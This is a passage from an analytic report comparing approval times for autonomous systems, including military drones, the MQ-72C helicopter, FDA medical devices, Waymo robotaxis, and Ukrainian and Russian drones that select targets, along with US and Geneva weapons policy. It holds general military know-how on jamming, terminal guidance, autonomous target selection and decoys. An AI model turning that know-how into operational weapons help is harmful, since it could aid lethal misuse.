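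Military service can help a drone gain access to civilian airspace. Shephard Media's *FAA grants Puma UAV commercial use certificate* describes the FAA's first restricted certificate for commercial work, which went to the Puma, a small drone that flew missions such as monitoring oil spills in the Arctic. The FAA could grant the certificate because the US military had already accepted the design. The certificate covered a remote region with few people, so the risk to bystanders was low.

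Armed forces can also face demands as strict as a civilian regulator's. General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* describes an 11-year effort to get a British military certificate for a large armed drone, costing more than $500 million and producing 140,000 pages of technical data. The company's customers wanted the certificate because it would help them fly in civilian airspace, so where an aircraft flies can affect approval time as much as who owns it.

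The US Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices by risk. A device that closely resembles one already on sale usually gets clearance in about five months. A new type of device with low or moderate risk often takes closer to a year. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires a clinical trial and then a review that can take a year or more. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump needed premarket approval. The company applied in June 2016, after a trial with 123 people, and received approval in late September.

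Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, gave patients a sedative during colonoscopies and reduced or stopped the drug if their oxygen level dropped or they stopped responding. The company applied for FDA approval in 2008. An expert panel supported approval, but the FDA refused it in 2010 and did not approve the machine until 2013. Hospitals bought few, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016. Civilian products can thus face Steckler's integration barrier too, though they face it after the regulator's decision.

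### One helicopter on two routes

Airbus is developing an uncrewed cargo helicopter, the MQ-72C, for the US Marine Corps. It is meant to carry ammunition and supplies between islands without risking a crew, in loads that could reach several hundred kilograms or more.

The design starts from the H145, a civilian helicopter whose military version, the Lakota, serves in the US Army. The Lakota already had its civilian certificate when the Army bought it in 2006, and the first one arrived within six months, so civilian approval of the airframe shortened the military purchase.

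Removing the pilot means that much of the approval work has to start again. In an April 2026 test, the MQ-72C helicopter assessed a landing site, detected obstacles and diverted to another site, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Marines Prepare MQ-72C Lakota Autonomous Helicopter for Pacific Combat Resupply*. Everstine's *Airbus Conducts Integrated MQ-72C Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) reports that it could avoid objects as large as a car and as small as an equipment case, but that engineers were still working on small rocks and uneven ground. In the seventh and latest test, which Airbus described in a statement of 28 October, operators more than 20 kilometres away took control with a tablet, ordered the helicopter through a series of autonomous manoeuvres and handed it back, according to Seapower's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous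 Flight Test* (2026). People still supervise the flight, but a badly chosen landing spot could kill someone on the ground before the operators could react.

The project uses the Pentagon's five-year route, so Airbus, which won its agreement in spring 2024, must produce an operational capability by spring 2029 (FW MAG, *Airbus successfully tests H145 autonomous helicopter*, 2026). The Marines plan to try the aircraft in the Pacific in 2027. Airbus's production targets range from a production-ready aircraft as early as 2028 (Everstine) to low-rate production by 2030 (Shephard Media, *Airbus outlines Logistics Connector plan and partners with L3Harris*).

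The civilian route has no comparable deadline. The MQ-72C weighs up to 8,378 pounds, well above the 1,320-pound limit in the FAA's 2025 proposal for routine long-distance drone flights. A civilian version would probably need criteria written specially for it, as Matternet's drone did. The Navy can clear its own aircraft to fly and can begin over the sea or on military ranges. Airbus's European business is developing a separate uncrewed H145, the U145, for civilian and military customers. It expects the U145 to enter service early in the next decade, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus unveils multi-domain U145 uncrewed helicopter*. If both plans hold, the marines will probably have an uncrewed H145 before any civilian operator does.

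The military plan may well slip. The MQ-8C was also an uncrewed version of a proven civilian helicopter, the Bell 407, and it took six years to go from first flight to clearance. Given that record and GAO's findings on the five-year route, the chance that marines will have standing permission to use the MQ-72C by the end of 2029 is probably below one half. A two-year delay would remove most of the MQ-72C's lead over the U145, if the U145 stayed on schedule.

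### Comparing the times

The next table gives each case two starting points. One is the first working prototype, which fits the definition of approval time. The other is the first major contract, permit or application, which is usually easier to date.

| System | Setting | Prototype | Contract, permit or application | Regular use allowed | Years from prototype | Years from paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
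| THAAD | Military | 1995 | 1992 | 2008 | 13 | 16 |
| MQ-8C | Military | 2013 | 2012 | 2019 | 6 | 7 |
| LUCAS | Military | Unclear | 2025 | 2026 | Unclear | Under 1 |
| MQ-72C (planned) | Military | 2013 | 2024 | 2029 | 16 | 5 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Civilian | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 | 8 | 5 |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Civilian | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 5 | 3 |
| Matternet drone | Civilian | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 | 5 | 4 |
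| Insulin pump | Civilian | 2006 | 2016 | 2016 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Sedasys | Civilian | By 2008 | 2008 | 2013 | 5 or more | 5 |

For LUCAS, the end date is its first use in combat. Replicator is left out because it was a plan to buy many systems, so it has no single prototype or authorisation that could be dated.

Civilian systems seem to reach authorised use much faster than military ones when the time is counted from the contract or application. But a military contract usually pays for development, so the count includes years of engineering, whereas a medical company does the engineering before it applies. Medtronic's researchers, for example, published a test of automated insulin delivery in ten patients in 2006, a decade before the FDA's quick decision. From prototype to authorised use, the two completed military cases took 6 and 13 years, and the civilian ones took between 5 and 10. That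 difference is too small, and the cases too few, to show that either setting is faster.

The choice of prototype is also partly arbitrary. According to FlightGlobal, Airbus had flown H145s without a crew as early as 2013, which gives the MQ-72C an approval time of 16 years. Counting from August 2025, when an H145 first flew with Airbus's current autonomy software, gives less than four years. Google's first car with nobody at the wheel drove on a public road in 2015, but the company had been testing automated cars with safety drivers since 2009. The best remedy is to use the same rule in both settings, such as the first time the machine did the whole task without a person, and to report how much the answer changes under another rule.

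The two measurements also end at different stages of adoption. A civilian regulator gives permission before most customers have decided whether to buy, whereas the US military has normally bought a weapon before clearing it for use. Sedasys reached authorised service in 2013 but never came close to routine service. The military can still lose interest in a weapon it has bought and cleared, as it did with the MQ-8C.

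Cancelled programmes create a larger bias because they never get an end date and drop out of the averages. GAO's 12-year figure leaves out six programmes that have not set a new delivery date, most of them because of long delays. GAO also lists three programmes that the Pentagon had ended or was close to ending: the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years, the Constellation frigate after five and a satellite control system after 13.

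A forecaster can correct for this by dividing the number of approvals by the total years that all programmes, including the failed ones, spent waiting. THAAD, the MQ-8C and LUCAS received three approvals in about 24 combined years of waiting, counted from their contracts, which is roughly 12 per cent a year for each programme. The three failed programmes add about 25 years and no approvals, which cuts the rate to 6 per cent. Six hand-picked programmes are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation shows that counting only successes can easily double the apparent rate.

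Civilian figures have the same flaw. The FDA generally doesn't publish applications that companies withdraw, and several driverless car developers closed before they could ask for permission to carry paying passengers. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down in 2022. A fair comparison would need a list of every serious prototype in both settings, with the date each was approved or abandoned.

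## Judging what war changes in the use of autonomous weapons

Most of the American approval times above date from years when nobody was attacking the United States. Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since February 2022 against an enemy that jams its radios, and both conditions should favour machines that act alone. Drones on both sides now steer themselves to targets that a pilot has picked, but drones that choose their own targets are still rare, and Ukraine's rules forbid them.

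### What jamming does to a drone

A drone pilot needs a radio link that carries video back and commands out. A jammer broadcasts noise on the link's frequencies until the receivers can no longer pick out the signal. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block it. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link the drone's "tether". When it breaks, most drones crash or wander off.

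If the link to the drone fails two seconds too early, the army loses the work of several people as well as a cheap aircraft. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera. Someone else watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides on the attack.

Drones tend to lose their link to the pilot late in the flight, usually after the pilot has seen the target. Armies put jammers near the things they want to protect, and a diving drone drops behind trees and buildings that block its signal.

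The autonomy a drone needs to complete its attack depends on how far it is from the target when the link fails. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and the lorry that the pilot chose will probably still be in view. If the link fails 10 kilometres out, the drone flies alone for almost seven minutes, and the lorry may have gone. Terminal guidance is enough for the last 500 metres, but over 10 kilometres the drone has to find something to attack by itself or fail, unless it is heading for something that can't move. Jammers that work at longer range therefore strengthen the case for letting drones select their own targets.

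### Navigation, terminal guidance and target selection

Headlines about "AI drones" run together several jobs that a pilot can hand over separately.

| Job | What the machine does | What a person still decides | Use in Ukraine by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Works out its position when GPS fails | Route and target | Common as an aid |
| Target recognition | Marks likely targets on the screen | Which one to attack | Common |
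| Terminal guidance | Follows a marked target until impact | The target | Widespread on both sides, but probably not yet used in most strikes |
| Target selection | Finds an object and attacks it | The area, and perhaps the type of target | Rare and disputed |

A drone that has lost GPS can navigate in two main ways. It can estimate its position by using motion sensors to add up every turn and change of speed since launch, but small errors accumulate, so the estimate gets worse the longer the drone flies. Or it can use a camera to compare the ground below with stored satellite pictures. Steckler notes that this works best for aircraft that fly high, because low-flying FPV drones have no comparable library of images to match. It also works poorly in low visibility and in places that change quickly, such as a town under shelling. The best methods combine several sensors, but each one adds weight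 and uses power that a small drone cannot spare.

For terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object in the video. The software stores what that patch of the picture looks like, searches for it in every new frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. Smoke can make the software lose the target, and it can switch to a similar vehicle nearby by mistake. According to Steckler, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about $300, and American weapons had terminal guidance decades ago. The change is that an army can now afford to put it on an expendable drone.

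Target recognition brings the software closer to choosing the target. *Found, struck* (2026), Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who said the AI could detect a target a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the soldier could see anything. The pilot then only accepts or rejects the box. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

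A single software change can let a drone that recognizes targets select them without waiting for the pilot's answer. Making that selection reliable is much harder, because the drone has to tell a working vehicle from a wreck and a soldier from a farmer while the enemy tries to confuse it. Steckler lists inflatable decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat as ways to do this.

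Bondar and Mande conclude that no one has fielded a drone that can do the whole job, although Russia has come closest. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. The experts broadly agree on what the drones do but differ over how reliable a machine must be before it counts as fielded.

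### How much terminal guidance helps

The best-known figure on the value of autonomy comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar wrote in March 2025. Steckler cites its estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. That would cut the average number of drones a unit uses for each one that gets through from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half.

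The improvement could be from 3.5-fold to eightfold, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Breaking Defense (2025) used the cautious end and wrote that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets.

Several things limit the estimate. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes were still imprecise. The sample was also small for this war. Breaking Defense put the number of AI-guided drones at about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of the total, though Bondar warned that the true figure could be much higher. The units that got the AI-guided drones first may have been more skilled than average, or may have saved them for easy targets. A fair test would give the same crews both kinds of drone on the same stretch of front, but few units at war have time for that. The Russians have also had more than a year and a half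 since then to adapt.

By Bondar's estimate, the Ukrainian military hoped to put AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. It probably fell short. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones had some AI but that most were still only as effective as their pilots. By the definition used here, terminal guidance has reached authorised service but perhaps not routine service.

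The estimate also concerns drones whose targets people had chosen. It is strong evidence for automating the last 500 metres, but it doesn't measure how often a drone would choose badly if it selected its own targets.

### The ten-drone test of 2024

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer and manufacturer. The story's date and title appear in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice that one of the institute's professors had commented on the story.

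Kokhanovskyy said the test took place near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal places it more precisely near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Operators programmed ten quadcopters before launch and set them to what the report called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their radio links, so nobody could watch the video or call them back, then searched the area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. He said the operators later sent ordinary drones to check the result and found that the autonomous drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

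UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes his statements as the only evidence that drones have killed soldiers with no person involved between sensor and strike. That assessment carries some weight because the outlet is Ukrainian and sympathetic to Ukraine's use of AI. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal considers confirmation unlikely.

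Retellings have made the account more definite than the original. Kokhanovskyy said a couple of soldiers were hit. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that two Russian soldiers were killed and said the manufacturer had "confirmed" the event, although nobody else had claimed it happened.

Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in saying the technology worked, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. But he described something those rules appear to forbid, and people seldom invent such things about themselves. The technology was also feasible in 2024, since software that marks vehicles and people on a screen already existed.

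The flight to inspect the damage could show that soldiers had been wounded or killed, but on an active front, artillery or another drone might have hit them. It could not show whether the quadcopters had passed over other people or whether anyone they attacked was trying to surrender. If each drone destroyed at most one target, no more than three of the ten succeeded, well below the rate that CSIS estimated for drones whose pilots had chosen the target. The rest may have crashed, missed or found nothing.

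The test more likely than not happened roughly as he described. The testimony for it is better than for the Kargu-2 in Libya, where no one involved has described an autonomous attack.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, reported in August that the New York Times had found that an experimental AI system guided the drone entirely by itself.

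The Insider, another exiled Russian outlet, summarised the same investigation in more detail. Operators had directed the aircraft to that gas station, but on the final stretch the drone chose its own target with software that its makers had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded nearby. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that the aircraft looked like a small model aeroplane, that the people it killed were sheltering, and that forensic analysis had found no link to an operator.

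The evidence for this attack is far better than for the Ukrainian test. The date, place and victims' names are known, and specialists who examined the wreckage found that the drone carried an Nvidia computer and had no link to a pilot. It is harder to prove what the drone was aiming at in its last seconds. Many of the newspaper's sources were Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in exposing Russian methods, although that gives them no obvious reason to make up the detail about the propane tank.

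"Fully autonomous" overstates what the machine did, though. People chose the gas station and the kind of object to attack, and the machine chose the specific object. Its autonomy resembled the Harpy's, except that it had to recognise a propane tank by sight.

The drone did not select the people it killed, either. They died because it failed to avoid a building, a steering error that a cruise missile or an inexperienced pilot could have made. One can blame autonomy because a pilot with a working link would have had a chance to pull away. One can also blame whoever sent a flying bomb to a gas station in a city, whatever software it carried.

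Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. That can be true only if mines do not count and Russia's V2U attack drone had not already killed anyone without a human in the loop.

The V2U is better evidence of a practice than either incident. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to recognise objects and make decisions. The drones flew through jamming, picked targets independently and stayed in groups by looking for markings on one another. The most natural explanation for the hardware and behaviour together is that the drones select their own targets. The lack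 of a control link alone would prove little, since many missiles have none after launch.

This isn't proof, because the engineers worked for one side in the war, and an observer who sees a drone dive on a lorry can't tell whether the drone chose the lorry or was flying to coordinates where the lorry happened to be. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates a V2U interception on the Pokrovsk front to October 2025. It also describes a newer Russian drone, the Geran-4, that finds and strikes targets by itself.

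Claims about Ukrainian drones need the same scepticism. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, states that Hornet drones struck supply routes around Mariupol in June "without human intervention". The column also presents the disputed Kargu-2 attack as a finding of the UN panel. Its description of drones that locked on to targets fits terminal guidance equally well.

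### Testing in two weeks

Ukraine has reportedly cut the testing of new systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, mostly by changing where testing happens. Ukrainian units try a new drone against the actual enemy and tell the manufacturer what went wrong, whereas a peacetime army writes a requirement, builds a test range and tries to imitate an enemy on it. More than 450 companies make drones and related equipment in Ukraine, and according to the Straits Times column, new versions now come days apart instead of years. Steckler writes that several American companies, including some owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, succeeded in Ukraine only after they began testing at the front.

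Jamming makes this speed necessary. If the enemy changes frequencies every few weeks, a drone that spends a year in testing arrives obsolete.

Urgency also weakened commanders' resistance to new drones. Senior Ukrainian officers at first disliked FPV drones, and later drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, because they looked crude. Steckler, citing the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, says that commanders gave in to front-line units once the alternative was losing more ground.

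Two weeks at the front is a good test of whether a drone flies, keeps its link and detonates its explosive, but it gives little evidence of how often software would pick the wrong person. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a unit would need about 300 strikes without a mistake. Someone would also have to check what each strike hit, which is often impossible when the drone has no video link.

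A short test therefore favours functions whose failures are obvious. A unit can easily tell when a drone with terminal guidance misses, but it may record a strike that kills a civilian behind enemy lines as a success. Rapid approval in Ukraine should carry over well to better guidance and navigation, but much less well to target selection.

### Why Ukraine still trains pilots

The evidence against a quick handover to machines is nearly as strong as the evidence for one. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it would hardly have done if it expected machines to replace them soon. Fibre-optic drones also keep a human pilot. Because the cable doesn't need a radio line of sight, the pilot can fly the drone behind a hill and control it until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, but the drone doesn't need software that can tell friend from foe.

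Ground robots are no more independent. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position without infantry. It adds that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable attack near Lyptsi in December 2024.

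Ukraine also has a rule against machines completing attacks alone, although sources describe it differently. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukrainian companies sell openly and the army uses every day. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage, which fits this practice better. Under that version, a pilot could confirm a target and let the software steer, but the 2024 test would have broken the rule.

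The rule was still in force on 19 August 2026, when UNITED24 Media published its article. No repeal has come to light since, and a repeal in the autumn would probably have drawn attention, because governments were preparing for a conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva. However, the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, which suggests that the rule is a clause in operating instructions that the ministry could change without a public debate.

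Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He expects a country that faces destruction to use whatever means it has. Two and a half years of evidence fit his claim about pressure, which is plausible, but not his prediction. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine has had the technology since at least 2024, yet the ministry has kept the rule.

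Ukraine has reasons beyond ethics to limit the autonomy of its drones. It depends on weapons and money from governments that support rules on autonomous weapons, and a drone that kills everything it sees would endanger Ukrainian soldiers nearby. Human pilots also still perform better than autonomous systems. All three conditions could change, and human pilots will probably lose their advantage.

Interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, may be the first exception. UNITED24 Media reports that they account for almost 30 per cent of the aircraft and missiles that Ukraine brings down, with success rates of up to 95 per cent when AI helps. Kokhanovskyy's planned battery would need a person only at the last step. Removing that person would endanger friendly aircraft but few civilians, and an object flying at 200 kilometres an hour towards a power station at night is easier to classify than a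 person in a trench.

### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed the original in November 2012, and the Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a version that runs to 24 pages instead of 15. The new version includes a flowchart of the decisions a programme must pass and sets up a working group to guide officials through the process. According to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits.

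The directive's core requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. No one has defined precisely what is appropriate. A commander who releases a drone over an empty stretch of desert, after checking what it can recognise, might satisfy the requirement without approving any particular strike. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It restricts them through senior reviews, which an official can waive.

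In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, though not the legal check. A law, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires that Congress be notified of waivers. A waiver is the most likely way for a war to shorten the American approval process. It could be granted within days, and the public might not learn of it until much later.

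On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it on 24 July, and no new version has surfaced publicly since. A forecaster should assume that the 2023 text still applies, but allow for the chance that a new one exists and is not public.

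People disagree about what the update should do. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone that strikes them. That would bring systems like Maven under the directive and could slow them down. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether enemies might try to turn allies against American bases by tricking autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. He also asked how it would protect people in the countries that host those bases.

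Written policy also matters less if programmes ignore it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report in which Congress's auditors found that military AI projects did not always follow the department's own guidelines. Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI. According to Bondar and Mande, the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, up from $225 million when it set the group up. Funding on that scale makes the update more likely to loosen the rules than to tighten them.

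### The Geneva conference

International law is even less of a restraint. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

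Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
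| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate", and its delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. JURIST reports that an expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will then decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

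The timetable matters most for a forecast. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and only for states that accept it. The last two new protocols each took almost three years from adoption to taking effect. Even if the experts finish in 2028 and every government agrees at once, a ban would probably not bind anyone until late 2031, about when the model question closes. It would bind Russia and the United States only if they accepted it. Governments that want stronger rules could write a separate treaty, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the states most likely to deploy autonomous weapons would stay out of it, as they stayed out of the mine treaty.

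The existing laws of war still apply, but lawyers disagree about how well they work when a drone loses contact with its pilot. Some say the commander who launches the weapon is responsible for what it does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that international criminal law requires intent, and that the operators in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. After the link breaks, courts could judge only what the operators did before launch. If that is right, jamming weakens the legal deterrent while raising the military reward for autonomy. But commanders have long fired at places they could not see, and courts have convicted some of them for reckless shelling. The difficulty would be more one of evidence than of law, because proving what a drone detected without a video link would be harder than proving where a shell landed.

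### Which barriers war removes

Steckler expects a total war against an equal enemy to reduce most of his eight barriers. Ukraine is the best place to check that prediction for target selection.

| Barrier | What war has done in Ukraine | Still a barrier to target selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Supplied data and constant trials, but also an enemy that adapts | Yes |
| Cultural inertia | Overcame commanders' dislike of cheap drones | Much less |
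| Bureaucratic processes | Cut testing to weeks | Much less |
| Political obstacles | Freed money, but made allies' opinions matter more | Partly |
| Industrial challenges | Raised demand for chips and parts that come from abroad | Yes |
| Testing and evaluation | Moved trials to the front, where mistakes are hard to see | Yes |
| Integration | Produced new units and tens of thousands of pilots trained to fly by hand | Yes |
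| Oversight | Left a ban on unverified strikes in place | Yes, by choice |

War is most effective at shortening the delays that people impose on themselves through committees, budget cycles and professional pride. It can't make a small computer recognise a surrendering soldier, and it makes parts for autonomous weapons harder to get. Russia, for example, has had to buy Nvidia computers for its drones through unofficial resellers.

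The kind of war matters as much as whether there is one. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, with AI helping to process them, yet Steckler concludes that this did not change how America fights. Enemy jamming was not keeping American pilots from flying, and the country was not in danger of defeat. Forecasters should therefore not assume that every American military operation creates pressure to remove human control. A war with China over Taiwan would come much closer to Ukraine's conditions, with long distances, heavy jamming and large losses.

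War also moves the three thresholds by different amounts. It makes a first use much more likely, because one unit with a prototype and a reason is enough. Authorised service comes more slowly. Two years after its reported test, Ukraine had still not approved a drone that chooses human targets. Russia may already have done so in effect, since units that launch V2Us repeatedly presumably have permission, but Moscow has published no authorisation. Under the model question, the judge would have to record Russia's deployment as not having happened until an order, an audit or a witness under oath came to light.

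## Judging how far cars, aircraft and medicine have got

Civilian machines are easier to measure against the three thresholds than Russian drones, because regulators publish permits and companies publish some of their results. By late 2026 driverless taxis had reached authorised service in more than a dozen American cities, but they still did a tiny share of the driving. Airliners have flown mostly on autopilot for decades, but airlines still put at least two pilots in every large jet. Doctors have handed a few narrow decisions entirely to machines but still make nearly all the others themselves.

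### Waymo's fleet

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its reported target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo offered service in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing another dozen cities (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

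Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, although the number of rides fell by 3 per cent from the previous quarter. Hubbard links the weak summer to Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months. In August the state let the company expand from five counties to 18, but Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually, so it is allowed to operate in more places than it yet serves.

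Waymo drives less than one in 2,000 of the more than 300 billion miles driven in California each year. Driverless taxis are in authorised service there but are far from routine, at least by share of miles driven.

### The insurance institute's study

The best outside evidence on Waymo's safety is the study by Teoh and colleagues, which supplied the crash rates for the break-even calculation. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains how they made two very different kinds of crash record comparable.

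Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until the rules changed in 2025, they had to include trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above roughly $1,000, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

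The researchers took the reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a person was driving and cases that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, while one after which somebody complained of pain but left the scene did not. Only 22 per cent met this standard. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company) and 10 involved other firms. In 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes, the car was driving without a human.

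Waymo covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, with 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone. The difference varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

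The researchers used judgement in sorting the crashes, but errors are very unlikely to have reversed the result. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 reportable crashes, so Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 Waymo crashes.

The study has other, more important gaps. It gives no crash rate for any company but Waymo because, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. It covers too few miles to compare deaths, and its data end in 2024, before most of Waymo's expansion. It compares the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a careful, sober driver may gain much less from switching. IIHS itself concluded that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

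### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a longer record, which covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows Waymo's injury figures beside the IIHS result for all reportable crashes.

| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
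|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The two columns of percentages measure different things, but the gap in San Francisco is still striking. Waymo's injury rate there is close to its rate in Phoenix, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records for ordinary cars, leaves out freeways, and gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its own cars drive most. This weighting is sensible because busy streets have more crashes, but it makes much of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depend on a statistical model of human driving.

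Waymo also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that federal researchers think go unreported. Without that adjustment the advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent, but the conclusion would be the same.

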